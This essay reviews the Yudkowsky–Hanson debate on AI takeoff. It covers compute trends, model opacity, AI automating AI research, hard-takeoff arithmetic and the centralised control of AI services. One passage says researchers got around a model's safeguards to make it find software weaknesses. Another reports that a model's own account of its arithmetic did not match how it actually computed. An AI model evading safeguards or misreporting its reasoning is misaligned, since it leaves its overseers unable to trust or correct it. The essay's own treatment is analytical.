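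Patel and Han scored the models on ten fairly easy sets of questions. With 10¹⁹ operations of training, the newer text was worth a 12-fold increase in computing power, and the newer methods only 3.7-fold. They warned that careful selection of text might matter less for large models, which have room to learn even from poor text. But it still matters at much larger scales. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) cites runs by Nvidia in which models with 8 billion parameters each trained on a trillion tokens, using nearly 5,000 times as much computing power as Patel and Han's largest runs. The average score on ten tests ranged from 53.2 to 60.1 depending on the text, a bigger difference than the paper's own architecture change made.

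One small project shows how all these gains combine. OpenAI spent about $43,000 on computing to train GPT-2 in 2019, and by early 2026 a program called nanochat could match it on a set of reasoning and knowledge tasks for $73. Byrnes (2026), in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, suggested how this roughly 600-fold saving might break down:

| Source of the saving | Factor |
|---|---|
| Cheaper hardware | 6 |
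| Better learning algorithms | 5 |
| Code that makes fuller use of the hardware | 2.5 |
| Better text | 8 |

These are guesses, and Byrnes says he has no experience training language models. But they fit the other evidence that a good deal of progress came from people getting better at choosing training data, rather than from bigger computers or discoveries about intelligence. This is closer to Hanson's view that content matters than to anything Yudkowsky proposed.

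The total rate of improvement is much less certain than these figures suggest. In a piece for Epoch AI, Ho's best guess is that better methods and data together now cut the computing power needed tenfold every year, but he thinks any factor from 2 to 50 is plausible. A tenfold annual gain would have made DeepSeek-V3 about a million times as efficient as GPT-2, which came out almost six years earlier. Their designs are fairly similar, and Ho doubts that the changes between them could explain such a large gain, which is one reason he also gives data much of the credit.

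### A lifetime of thought and a training run

Moravec estimated that matching the brain would take 10¹⁴ operations a second, and the top of Kurzweil's range was 10¹⁶. Thirty years is about 10⁹ seconds, so a brain would perform about 10²³ operations in that time by Moravec's figure and 10²⁵ by Kurzweil's upper figure. The training figures below come from Epoch AI, except for GPT-3's. Grok 4's is from Epoch AI's summary of its research, and the others are from its *Models over 1e25 FLOP*.

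| | Operations |
|---|---|
| Thirty years of a brain, by Moravec's estimate | 10²³ |
| Training GPT-3 (2020) | 3 × 10²³ |
| Thirty years of a brain, by Kurzweil's higher estimate | 10²⁵ |
| Training GPT-4 (2023) | 2 × 10²⁵ |
| Training GPT-4.5 (2025) | 6 × 10²⁵ |
| Training Grok 4 (2025) | 5 × 10²⁶ |

Some models from 2026 are probably even larger. *Model size scaling in 2023-2031*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gives a guess of 1.3 × 10²⁷ for one of them.

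Language models became widely useful at about the point where their training used as much computation as a human brain performs in a lifetime. This match with Moravec's and Kurzweil's estimates looks impressive but may be luck, because they were estimating the computation needed to run a mind rather than to train one.

A fairer comparison is with the computation needed to run a model. GPT-3 needs about two operations per parameter for each token, or 3.5 × 10¹¹. If it writes ten tokens a second, it performs 3.5 × 10¹² operations a second, about a thirtieth of Moravec's figure and less than a two-thousandth of Kurzweil's. This doesn't show that either estimate was too high, because GPT-3 was much less capable than a person. But it shows that training and running a model can take very different amounts of computation, which the brain estimates did not consider.

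Moravec argued more broadly that working programs would follow once researchers had enough computing power. That argument has held up better than his arithmetic, and AlexNet and its successors fit it well.

### The desktop and the ten insights

Yudkowsky guessed that a desktop computer from 2008 could run a mind about as capable as a person's. The guess looks very different if one applies it to making the mind instead of running it. A good desktop of that time could perform roughly 5 × 10¹⁰ operations a second, and training GPT-3 at that speed would have taken about 200,000 years.

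Running a model takes far less computing power than training one. Ho notes that gpt-oss-20b, a small open-weight model that OpenAI released in 2025, does substantially better than GPT-3 on a broad multiple-choice exam, although its training took about the same amount of computing power. It uses only 3.6 billion of its parameters for each token, which takes about 7 × 10⁹ operations. A desktop from 2008 could in principle have run it at up to seven tokens a second, but most lacked the memory. A model this small is still well short of a person's general ability, so Yudkowsky's guess remains unproven, though it is no longer obviously absurd.

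The guess turned out to be a poor prediction, though. As 1a3orn points out, someone who believed Yudkowsky in 2008 would have been extremely surprised by what happened from 2012 to 2020. The computing power used in machine learning doubled about every six months, and better performance nearly always required that growth. Even start-ups that try to use modest hardware now buy machines that would have been the world's most powerful supercomputers in 2008.

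Yudkowsky later defended his view by arguing that AI had needed so much hardware because of "cognitive limitations of the researchers rather than a basic fact about computer science". This could be true, since evolution produced the brain without large-scale computing hardware and nobody has shown that today's methods are the best possible. But the defence replaces a forecast about what people would do with a claim about what much cleverer people could have done, and it's hard to see what evidence from the past 15 years could count against that claim.

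It also assumes that researchers can recognise good ideas using small computers. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* describes some advances that bring little benefit, or even make things worse, until developers use a great deal of computing power. Kaplan's error did little harm at the scale of his own experiments, and researchers needed many expensive training runs to discover it. A brilliant theorist might have predicted the error, but a researcher with a desktop computer would have had almost no way to check that prediction.

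The claim about "ten insights" has held up better. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that one change of architecture accounts for 72% of the logarithmic gain, which would mean that a few ideas mattered far more than the rest. Training models to reason may be another such idea, since Epoch AI found that it brought as large an improvement as the transformer on some tests. Hanson expected progress to consist mainly of small improvements, and that view looks worse by this measure.

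But the measure leaves out much of the work that Hanson had in mind. Patel and Han think research on model design was valuable mainly because it made larger amounts of computing power usable at all. As developers trained bigger models on more chips, calculations became unstable, memory ran out and training became extremely slow. Engineers had to fix each of these problems. Their fixes may save very few operations on a small model, but large models could not have been trained without them. 1a3orn recalls that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, likewise described GPT-4 as better than GPT-3 in a hundred little ways.

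The big ideas also differed from the advances in understanding thought that Yudkowsky had expected. The transformer lets a network compare all the words in a passage at once, which suits chips that do many calculations in parallel. Hoffmann's correction is a rule for dividing computing power between a larger model and more training text. In a 2019 essay, *The Bitter Lesson*, the AI researcher Richard Sutton argued that methods which make good use of more computing power keep beating methods built on human expertise. A 2026 article on Econlib adds that insight is still necessary, but people now use it to shape and steer learning systems instead of writing intelligence into them directly.

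### Whether a much cheaper design is possible

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, argued in 2025 that researchers have yet to find a far more efficient kind of AI. He expects it to replace language models, to learn without depending on a huge collection of human text, and to need very little computing power to reach general intelligence. Byrnes thinks that, apart from the transformer and Hoffmann's correction, better learning algorithms have improved training efficiency less than tenfold since 2018. He takes this to suggest that researchers quickly get close to the best that a given approach can do, so another large saving would have to come from a new approach. He admits that this is not very strong evidence.

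The best reason to take the case for insight seriously is how few words people need to learn language. Someone who listened to speech at 150 words a minute, without sleeping, would hear about 2.4 billion words in 30 years. GPT-3 trained on more than 100 times as many tokens and was still much worse at reasoning than an adult. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because people also learn by seeing and acting, and they inherit brains that evolution shaped over a very long time. Still, it is evidently possible to learn language from far fewer words than GPT-3 used.

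The brain estimates give a rough idea of how much computation such a design might need. A hundred modern AI chips, each performing about 10¹⁵ operations a second, could perform Moravec's 10²³ operations in 12 days, at a price a small company could easily afford. Kurzweil's 10²⁵ would take them just over three years. A desktop from 2008 would have needed more than 60,000 years even for Moravec's figure. If the brain is a good guide, Byrnes could be right about 2020s hardware while Yudkowsky was wrong to think a seed AI could learn on 2008 hardware. An artificial design might be far more efficient than the brain, but there is no working example of one.

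### The routes through the brain

Kurzweil was right that growing computing power would bring capable AI, but his plan to get the software from brain scans did not work out. Neural networks borrow some general ideas from the brain, such as simple units with adjustable connections, but the transformer's designers did not copy it from a scan.

Hanson thought in 2008 that whole brain emulation was slightly more likely than hand-coded AI to arrive first. Nobody has yet emulated a human brain. In 2024 a team published a complete wiring diagram of an adult fruit fly's brain, which has about 139,000 neurons, but a human brain has more than 600,000 times as many. A wiring diagram also leaves out much of what an emulation needs, such as exactly how strong each connection is and how it changes when the animal learns.

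Neither brain emulation nor deep learning required anyone to understand intelligence first. But emulation still needed better microscopes and much more knowledge of biology, while deep learning needed text and chips, which companies could collect or buy in enormous quantities.

### Designed or grown

At the 2007 Singularity Summit, the venture capitalist Steve Jurvetson predicted that people would create AI with evolutionary algorithms. He thought the resulting systems would be so complex that their makers would understand the process that produced them but not how they worked, much as biologists understand evolution better than they understand any particular animal.

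He was wrong about the algorithm but right about nearly everything else. An evolutionary algorithm makes random changes to many copies of a program and keeps the copies that do best. Testing a separate change to each of GPT-3's 175 billion weights would take 175 billion trials, whereas deep learning calculates a useful direction in which to adjust every weight at once, using about twice the computation needed to make a prediction. Both methods select for results, and neither produces an explanation of how the finished system gets them. Engineers know every step of the training procedure and can print out every weight, but they can learn very little about how the system works from reading the weights.

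Yudkowsky's main complaint was the opacity of language models when he debated Max More and two other veterans of the Extropians list, Anders Sandberg and Natasha Vita-More, in January 2026. According to Mindplex's *An extropian festival* (2026), he called the models "black boxes" and argued that a superintelligence built this way would inevitably lead to human extinction. Other participants replied that language models were only tools for building the next kind of AI, which could be a "white box" that reasons openly, like a scientist. Yudkowsky himself had once hoped to build something similar. Nothing about today's training methods makes a transparent successor likely, and the article's author, a committed transhumanist, also doubted that the next system would be transparent.

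The author answered that any sufficiently complex system, including another person, must be opaque to some degree. This is true, but people have had thousands of years to learn what to expect from one another, and a person, unlike an AI, can't be run as a million copies.

Researchers can now see some of what happens inside these models. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), a team at Anthropic asked Claude for the capital of the state containing Dallas. They found internal activity that represented Texas, and when they replaced it with activity representing California, the model answered "Sacramento" instead of "Austin". When the model added 36 and 59, one part of the network estimated the size of the answer while another worked out the last digit. But when they asked the model how it had done the sum, it described carrying the one, the method taught in school.

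The team got a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and most of those prompts were short. Yudkowsky's complaint is therefore too strong if it means nobody can look inside a language model at all. The narrower claim that nobody can reliably tell why a model did what it did is much harder to dismiss, especially when the model's own account of its reasoning can be wrong.

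## Would progress be sudden and stay in one project?

How much computing power AI needs also affects how suddenly one project could pull ahead. If a few ideas were enough, an AI on a computer in someone's basement might find them and become far cleverer overnight. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* points out that if the AI also needed an enormous number of chips, it would have to buy, rent or steal them, which takes longer and is easier to notice.

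Yudkowsky expected a "fast, local increase in capability". He meant that one AI would get far ahead of everyone else in weeks or hours, rather than years or decades, and could soon produce technology that would take people decades to develop. Hanson also expected machine intelligence to make the economy grow very quickly, but he thought AIs, their owners and the businesses around them would keep improving one another, so no single project would leave the rest behind.

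How fast AI progresses and whether that progress stays in one project are separate questions. Progress could be very fast everywhere at once, or one company could pull ahead of the others over a decade. Vinge's hope for a soft takeoff was only about speed. So far there is much better evidence about how widely progress is shared than about how fast it will be.

### Why Yudkowsky expected gains to stay put

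In 2008 Yudkowsky found it very hard to imagine any two of the designs presented at AGI conferences exchanging knowledge. A chess program could use a database of old games, but nobody sold ready-made knowledge that would plug into any new AI. He thought even AIs with the same design would have trouble exchanging knowledge. If two of them saw an apple for the first time and developed their own ideas about it, their thoughts would be "effectively written in a different language". He expected this problem to get worse before it got better as AIs became more sophisticated.

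He thought the same about improvements to an AI's code. An AI that found a better way to store memories could install it in itself at once, but could not easily sell the change to an AI with a different design, so the benefits would build up inside the project that made the improvement. This conclusion depended on AGI projects remaining as different from one another as they were in 2008. If they did, he wrote, their improvements "will definitely stay put". By 2011 he accepted that chess programs had gained from shared techniques, but he kept his overall view.

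Hanson thought AI designs varied so much only because the field was young. New technologies usually appear in many forms, as cars did when some ran on steam, and then settle on whatever works best. Once most people use one design, choosing another becomes expensive. He expected AI designs to converge in this way, which would make knowledge and improvements easier to share.

### How skills move between models

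AI designs did converge. Nearly all leading systems are neural networks, and most use the transformer, so improvements to the transformer can help with speech and images as well as text.

Developers also often reuse trained models. Google's BERT, a language model from 2018, turns a sentence into lists of numbers that capture much of its meaning, and other developers can use those numbers in their own programs. Someone who wants to spot diseased leaves can start with a network trained on everyday photographs and train it a little further on pictures of leaves. Because the network already detects edges, textures and shapes, it needs far fewer examples than a new one would.

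Two models that began as copies of the same network can even share skills through simple arithmetic. Suppose one developer trains a copy of an image generator on watercolours, and another trains a copy on pictures of a particular dog. If a weight has the value *w*₁ in the first model and *w*₂ in the second, someone can build a third model in which that weight is

*w* = (*w*₁ + *w*₂) / 2

and do the same for every other weight. 1a3orn notes that such averages can combine what the two models learned, so the third model may be able to paint the dog in watercolour.

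Averaging two networks usually fails if developers trained them separately from the start. If unit 17 responds to fur in one network and to wheels in the other, the averaged unit responds weakly to both and is no use for either. Yudkowsky was partly right about the apple, because each network does develop its own internal code. But developers can avoid the problem by starting both networks from the same trained model, or by training one model on text that another generates.

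DeepSeek used the second method with R1, its reasoning model. It trained smaller models from Alibaba and Meta on R1's written answers, and they became much better at mathematics. DeepSeek didn't have to decipher R1's weights, because R1's reasoning was already in words. Yudkowsky had thought that just creating a common language for different AIs to exchange facts would take "an immense amount of work". Language models already had one because they had all learned from human writing.

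Methods can spread even when their inventors try to keep them secret. OpenAI did not disclose how it trained o1, but only months after its release, DeepSeek published how it had trained R1, another reasoning model.

AI designs have become more alike since 2008, so Yudkowsky's reason for expecting gains to stay in one project did not hold up. Gains could still stay in one project for another reason, such as secrecy or a large advantage in chips.

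### The 2023 tally and the replies to it

These two questions about sharing did much to put Hanson ahead in 1a3orn's 2023 review of the debate:

| Question | Whose view 1a3orn favoured |
|---|---|
| Was Cyc a promising approach? | Yudkowsky's |
| Would AI come before brain emulation? | Yudkowsky's, slightly |
| Could AI systems easily exchange knowledge? | Hanson's |
| Would one project's improvements help other projects? | Hanson's |
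| Did algorithms matter much more than computing power? | Hanson's |
| Did accumulated human knowledge matter much? | Perhaps Hanson's, slightly |
| Would progress need a few big insights or many small ones? | Hanson's on one reading, Yudkowsky's on another |

1a3orn concluded that Hanson had probably done a little better. A reader who gave Cyc enough weight could call it a draw, and one who weighted the topics differently could say Hanson had done much better. But the two questions about sharing overlap a lot, so counting them separately gives Hanson some credit twice.

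1a3orn also concluded that forecasters should prefer patterns that have already made successful predictions over patterns identified in hindsight. Hanson had mostly relied on economic patterns with that kind of record, such as the tendency of new technologies to converge. Yudkowsky had relied more on patterns he found by looking back at human evolution, and his predictions about computing power mostly failed. The advice is useful, but it comes from only a handful of predictions by two people.

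One objection to the tally is that people did the sharing, whereas Yudkowsky was discussing AIs that trade knowledge among themselves. 1a3orn conceded in 2023 that AIs were not yet independent enough to do this. Who copies an improvement usually doesn't matter, but people can decide to stop sharing, and they are slow. A developer may need months to hear about a method, test it and train a new model with it, which would be far too long to keep up with a rival's AI that was improving every day.

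Hanson also expected broad ability to require many specialised tools. A single model that can translate, write code and give advice is evidence against this. Yudkowsky later said that "Robin did not think something like GPT-3 should exist". He claimed that even his own position had not gone far enough, because systems like GPT-3 had simpler designs and wider abilities than he had expected.

1a3orn could not find in the e-book the argument about car design that Yudkowsky remembered making. In the nearest passage 1a3orn found, Yudkowsky argued that an AI able to do biology research about as well as a person could also learn many other jobs. He compared an AI with only one such skill to an economy that could make toasters but not light bulbs. This argument predicts that a capable AI will have broad abilities, but not that its design will be simple. His belief that only a few insights were missing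 doesn't predict a simple design either. 1a3orn observes that a few insights are enough to explain how to steer a rocket, but rockets are still complicated.

The success of general models should count against Hanson to some extent, even if Yudkowsky did not clearly predict it. It also makes a local takeoff somewhat easier to imagine, because a company can improve its work in many fields at once by improving one general model, instead of having to improve a thousand separate tools.

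Neural networks can now finish a skilled programmer's day of work and prove famous conjectures. This makes it much harder to object, as one could in 2023, that they spread because they made money and might be a dead end on the way to AGI.

### What a lead of a few months is worth

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google build models of broadly similar ability. On a score that combines many tests, the best Chinese models were about four months behind the leaders in mid-2026, though the real gap may be larger. Companies also have stronger unreleased models, so comparisons of public models can understate a lead.

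No project has pulled far ahead, which is what Hanson would have expected. But Yudkowsky expected a project to pull far ahead only after its AI had become good at improving itself, so a close race before then is weak evidence against him.

A lead of a given number of months is also worth more when progress is faster. Suppose the ability of the best AI doubles every *T* months and a follower is *L* months behind. The leader is then ahead by a factor of

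2^(*L*/*T*)

If the lead *L* is 4 months and ability doubles once a year, the leader is only about 1.26 times as capable as its followers. If ability doubles every month, the same lead makes it 16 times as capable, and if it doubles every week, about 130,000 times. Nobody has a good unit for measuring ability in this way, but the point doesn't depend on one. Followers could copy everything exactly four months late and still end up far behind, so to keep up they would have to copy faster as the leader sped up.

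### How much of the research AI now does

A takeoff like the one Yudkowsky described would begin with AI doing more and more of the research that improves it. In September 2026 Anthropic estimated how far this had gone at the company. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* presents the estimate as one of three measures for the public to follow. The other two are how well people oversee AI agents and how a company divides its computing power.

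The scale came from Epoch AI, which had divided the work of a leading AI company into more than sixty tasks and rated each from 0 to 5 for how far AI could automate it. Anthropic used ratings from its own models. According to Reuters' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* (2026), Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from 1% in March, and worked with people on more than 90%. Claude did none of the measured work fully autonomously. About 30,000 AI agents were doing research and engineering on the company's main internal platform at any one time.

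The rise since March is striking, but a company estimated it from its own work, using its own models as judges. The share of work that AI leads also doesn't measure how much faster the work gets done. If the 26% that Claude leads had once taken 26% of everyone's time and now took none, and nothing else changed, the whole job would go only about 1.35 times as fast (1/0.74). Any larger gain would have to come from the work that people and Claude do together.

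Anthropic had also reported that its staff added eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a researcher at the AI evaluation group METR, explained that this does not mean eight times as much research, because coding is only part of the job. If research output depends equally on code and on everything else, so that it grows with the square root of each, eight times the code would give √8, or about 2.8, times the output. Kwa tried several economic models, and all implied that coding agents had more than doubled what a researcher could do. This assumes that the new code is as good and concise as the old, and some of Kwa's colleagues disagreed with the conclusion.

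### METR's visit to Anthropic

The best outside evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR staff spent more than eleven weeks at the company, interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it did from March 2024 to October 2025, at least on tasks with clear instructions. They would not have been surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3.

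The estimate relies heavily on an index that combines scores from many tests. Since October 2025, Anthropic's models had gained points on it 1.9 times as fast as before. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from every developer gave 1.4. The higher figure for Anthropic could mean that it was pulling away from its rivals, but Bot Mutiny reports two other explanations that METR considered. The index may have understated Anthropic's earlier progress, or other companies may have tuned their models more closely to the tests.

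METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration, and guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of it. This gives some support to Yudkowsky's idea of feedback, because better AI seems to be helping people make better AI sooner. But AI could not yet make very important contributions to the central parts of model training on its own, although Anthropic's researchers saw "signs of life". METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would stop the acceleration over the next year (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*).

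Readers have to take much of this on trust, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. It said it wanted to protect information that "could accelerate other AI developers". This explanation is evidence for both sides of the argument about sharing. Anthropic evidently thinks its discoveries would work for its rivals, as Hanson predicted, but it is keeping them to itself, so some gains may stay local even though the designs are compatible.

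### The forecast of November 2026

Five days after METR published its assessment, the forecasting group behind the scenario *AI 2027* brought its own forecast forward sharply. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, worked out that if METR was right, AI had made progress at Anthropic about 1.7 times as fast. This is roughly what one gets by counting 80% of a doubling on a logarithmic scale:

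2^0.8 ≈ 1.74

The result surprised them. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model had implied a less than 4% chance of this much acceleration by November 2026. The result was also about five months ahead of their scenario.

They now try to predict when a "superhuman AI researcher" will arrive, which is roughly when an AI company would choose AI researchers alone over the world's best human researchers without AI. Everyone in the group now thinks this will probably happen in 2027 unless people deliberately slow AI down a great deal. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had expected it soonest, previously gave even odds that it would happen before 2029. The group also sees a 35–65% chance that AI will be better than top human experts at virtually every task before 2028.

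Lifland and colleagues got their dates in several ways:

| Method | When it predicts a superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent improvement in AI's judgement about research | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the growth in how much staff say AI speeds them up | Mid-2028 |
| Extend Anthropic's figures for how much research AI does | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in how much each gain in ability speeds up research | July or December 2027 |
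| Run their full model and keep only the runs that match METR's estimate | February 2027 |

The dates agree fairly well, but much of the evidence comes from one company, so the agreement is less reassuring than it seems. If Anthropic's pace had risen 1.3-fold instead of twofold, which METR considers quite possible, the same calculation would attribute only a 1.2-fold acceleration to AI. METR warns that staff may overestimate how much AI helps them. Its full model gave a later date when required to match a smaller acceleration in May as well as the November figure.

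The forecast makes a stronger claim about how fast progress would be than about whether it would stay in one project. Lifland and colleagues think China could probably steal the recipe for training a superhuman AI researcher, and perhaps even the model's weights. The leading project might then lose much of its advantage when it mattered most. Hanson had expected improvements to spread mainly through trade and imitation, but theft would spread them too.

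### From faster research to a hard takeoff

A lasting increase in the speed of research is still very different from a takeoff in weeks or hours. The pace of progress depends in large part on how quickly the research gets harder. Suppose that whenever AI's ability doubles, AI does research twice as fast, but the next doubling takes *k* times as much research as the last. Each doubling then takes *k*/2 times as long as the one before.

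If *k* is 3, progress slows down, and if *k* is 2, it continues at the same rate. If *k* is 1.5 and the first doubling takes 12 months, the second takes 9 months, the third 6.75, and so on. Even an endless series of such doublings would be over in

12 / (1 − 0.75) = 48 months

The first 14 doublings would take just over 47 months, and the rest would happen in the last 26 days. Someone checking after two years would have seen only two doublings and might reasonably have expected years of gradual progress. METR's observations at Anthropic are therefore compatible with either a soft or a hard takeoff.

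This calculation leaves out limits that would slow real progress. Today's models gain most of their new abilities through training, which can take weeks or months for a large model, and many experiments also need a lot of computing time. A brilliant AI researcher could design better experiments but would still have to wait for the results. Yudkowsky imagined an AI that could rewrite its own code and use the improvement immediately. Unless AI systems learn to do something like this, a takeoff in hours looks very unlikely. A takeoff over months would still be extremely fast compared with any earlier technology.

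### What would favour each side

| What to watch | Would favour Yudkowsky | Would favour Hanson |
|---|---|---|
| The leader's advantage | Rivals with similar numbers of chips fall further and further behind | Rivals keep catching up, and do so faster as the leader speeds up |
| Leaked or published methods | They hardly help other projects | Other projects quickly put them to use |
| The source of faster progress | AI keeps speeding up its own improvement with the same chips | Progress slows whenever chips, data or outside suppliers run short |
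| The rest of the economy | One project transforms many fields while most businesses carry on as before | Many industries speed up together |

Some outcomes would be hard to score. If one company pulled ahead because it had bought most of the world's chips, progress would have been local, but not because its AI had an incompatible design. If governments paused the largest training runs, slow progress afterwards would be weak evidence of how fast AI could have advanced without the pause.

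An uneventful 2027 would count heavily against the AI Futures Project's forecast. It would count much less against Yudkowsky's position in the original debate, because he had refused to give a date, writing "I don't know which decade and you don't know either".

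## Did AI become a central service or a personal possession?

In the 2000s, Nicholas Carr expected computing to become a central utility like electricity, while John Smart looked forward to a software double for each person. Both forecasts could come true, because where the computing happens, who controls the system, and how well it fits a particular person are separate questions. A bank account, for example, is specific to one customer, but the bank runs it and can freeze it. Even if several AI companies compete closely, everyone else can still depend on them.

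### Where the computing happens

Most AI computing happens in data centres that a few companies own or rent. Morales (2026), in *Big tech spends more than $1 trillion on AI infrastructure*, estimated that big technology companies such as Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta would spend about $745 billion on AI infrastructure in 2026.

Their longer-term commitments are even larger. Bloomberg counts more than $3 trillion for those four companies and Oracle, according to *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion* (Stanciuc, 2026). *AI基建掀起军备竞赛* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家, divides the total into about $1.3 trillion in leases and $1.9 trillion in other purchases. Alphabet alone has promised more than $1 trillion, nearly eight times as much as a year earlier. Nearly half of Meta's $800 billion is for data-centre leases that have not started yet, some of which run for 30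 years. The totals also include spending that has little to do with data centres, such as Meta's on consumer gadgets and Amazon's on films and other content.

These commitments show what the companies expect, but the companies could be wrong. Meta would still owe the rent even if small models on people's own computers became good enough for most work.

Training is the hardest part of AI to do outside a data center. Epoch AI estimates that Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot, took 5.8 × 10²⁴ operations to train. A gaming card that managed 10¹⁴ useful operations a second would need about 1,800 years to perform that many.

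In principle, 1,800 volunteers with such cards could do the same arithmetic in a year, but their computers would have to keep exchanging updates to the weights. For a model with a trillion weights, at two bytes each, one full set of updates is 2 terabytes. A home connection would take about 44 hours to upload that at 100 megabits a second, and training involves many thousands of updates. Researchers can compress the updates and exchange them less often, but data centre cables are thousands of times as fast.

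Running a finished model at home is much easier than training one there, though a data centre can run it more cheaply by serving many users at once. To produce each token, a chip has to read the model's weights from its memory. If the weights take up 20 GB and the chip can read 2,000 GB a second, it can read them all 100 times a second, which gives a single user 100 tokens a second. If 40 people use the model at once, the chip can produce a token for each of them from a single reading of the weights, or 4,000 tokens a second in total. Adding users keeps raising the total until the chip runs out of time for the arithmetic or memory for the users' conversations.

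Carr was right that computing would become more centralized, largely because sharing equipment is cheaper, as he argued. He was writing about ordinary business software, and sharing turned out to have an even greater economic advantage for language models.

### Who can switch it off

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released two versions of its best model. Fable 5 was for general use, and Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, was for a small group of organisations working on cyber defence. Three days later, the US government ordered the company to cut off access for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) announced that the company was disabling both models for everyone. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) later explained that Anthropic had no reliable way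 to check users' nationality on the spot.

The government had learned that researchers at Amazon could get around Fable's safeguards and make it find weaknesses in software. Anthropic replied that several less capable models could find the same weaknesses.

Very few people had to agree to the order. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* explains that the Commerce Department can privately tell a company that it needs an export licence. The department had often done this to stop sales of chip-making equipment to particular Chinese buyers, but never on anything like this scale. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) notes that the controls covered both the models and access to them. An official later told Congress that other agencies had not reviewed the decision and did not need to, according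 to S&P Global (2026).

In late June the department let more than 100 American companies and agencies use Mythos again, and on 1 July Anthropic restored Fable worldwide. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) describes a continuing risk that the government could switch the models off again. The German broadcaster DW reports that officials also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to approved partners.

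Users of Fable had no say in any of this, however well it suited them. But Anthropic's other models and its competitors' models kept working, so most people could switch to something slightly worse within minutes. This made the episode less disruptive than a power cut, because customers are less exposed when a utility has several suppliers than when it is a monopoly.

An order like this would have had much less effect on an open-weight model. The government could have told the developer to stop distributing it, but copies that people had already downloaded would have kept running.

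That is also the best argument against open-weight models. Before Fable returned, Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks the Amazon researchers' technique more than 99% of the time, and it could apply the filter to every user at once. No developer can impose a filter on copies of a model that people have already downloaded. According to an October 2026 report in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, produced working attacks for about $1,000 each when given security fixes for the Firefox browser that were public but had not yet reached users.

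Anthropic's filter also blocks more harmless programming requests than before and passes them to an older model, so customers do not fully control which model answers them.

### Who keeps the conversations

Character.AI lets people talk to invented characters, often for months, and stores every exchange on its servers (TechSpot, *42 state attorneys general move to block Character.AI's sale of user chats*, 2026). When the company went bankrupt in October 2026, those conversations became part of the assets it had to sell.

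The Character.AI chats in the planned auction came from more than 21 million American accounts, 2.1 million of them registered to minors. Users had told "therapist" and "physician" characters about self-harm, eating disorders and suicidal thoughts. According to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Challenges Plan to Auction Off Character.AI Users' Private Chats* (2026), each chat was linked to a profile with an internet address and, for users the company had flagged, a risk score.

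The first bidder, Smirks and Pangs, offered $10 million and had existed for one day when Character.AI chose it. Rijo (2026), in *Character.ai's $10m sale hinges on moving chats without further consent*, reports that the company's privacy promises would have ended once the sale was complete. Hong (2026), in *Character.AI will auction chats from 2.1 million minors' accounts Tuesday*, reports that the agreement did not limit how the buyer could use the information or whom it could pass it to.

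Forty-two attorneys general asked the bankruptcy court to reject these terms. They pointed out that Character.AI had told users in its privacy policy, "we do not sell personal information for monetary consideration". They wanted any sale to leave out children's chats and other sensitive information.

Smirks and Pangs won the auction in early December with a bid of more than $32 million. According to *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), accounts belonging to under-18s will not go to the buyer, which is part of what the attorneys general wanted. But they had also objected to the sale of chats that people wrote as minors, and the announcement doesn't mention users who have since turned 18. The court was due to consider the sale on 7 and 8 December.

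Character.AI replied that the buyer wanted to run the service, and that moving the records would let people keep their characters and chat histories. Many users probably do want that. But while the owner of a diary keeps it even if the shop that sold it goes bankrupt, these histories are only useful on a platform the users don't own. They have to accept whoever buys the platform or lose something they may have spent years on.

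### Software that remembers its user

AI has become personal mainly in how it adapts to each user. The leading assistants can now use what a user told them in earlier conversations. The service usually saves notes or old chats, finds the ones that seem relevant, and adds them to the model's input. If someone mentions a nut allergy in March and asks for a pie recipe in June, the assistant can suggest one without nuts.

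This takes very little computing. A thousand notes of 20 words each come to about 120 KB of text, less than a typical photograph. Everyone can use the same model weights, so a company can serve millions of people from the same data centre and still give each a different assistant.

The Acceleration Studies Foundation, which organised a 2005 debate on talking computers, was right to expect personal histories and preferences to matter so much. It hoped that seven-word requests, about half the length of an average spoken sentence, might be common by 2015. It imagined people asking for their monthly progress in a skill, or for a five-minute explanation of anything. Language models can easily give such explanations. They can also report on progress if they have the records, so the main obstacle is now often the user's willingness to share them. The foundation's hope of spreading the computing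 across many people's machines has held up less well, since most personal assistants depend on a few companies' servers.

Some companies now promise AI that does much more than remember its users. In *Personal Superintelligence*, a letter from July 2025, Meta's chief executive Mark Zuckerberg described an AI that would know its users deeply, understand their goals and help achieve them. He expected people to use it through devices such as glasses that see and hear what they do. By contrast, he said, others in the industry wanted to direct superintelligence centrally to automate all valuable work.

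Zuckerberg promises AI that fits its user, but that leaves open who would control it. Meta published the weights of its earlier Llama models, but Epoch AI lists Muse Spark, released in April 2026, as available only through Meta's servers. Glasses that record a user's whole day would also give Meta far more data to keep than Character.AI ever had.

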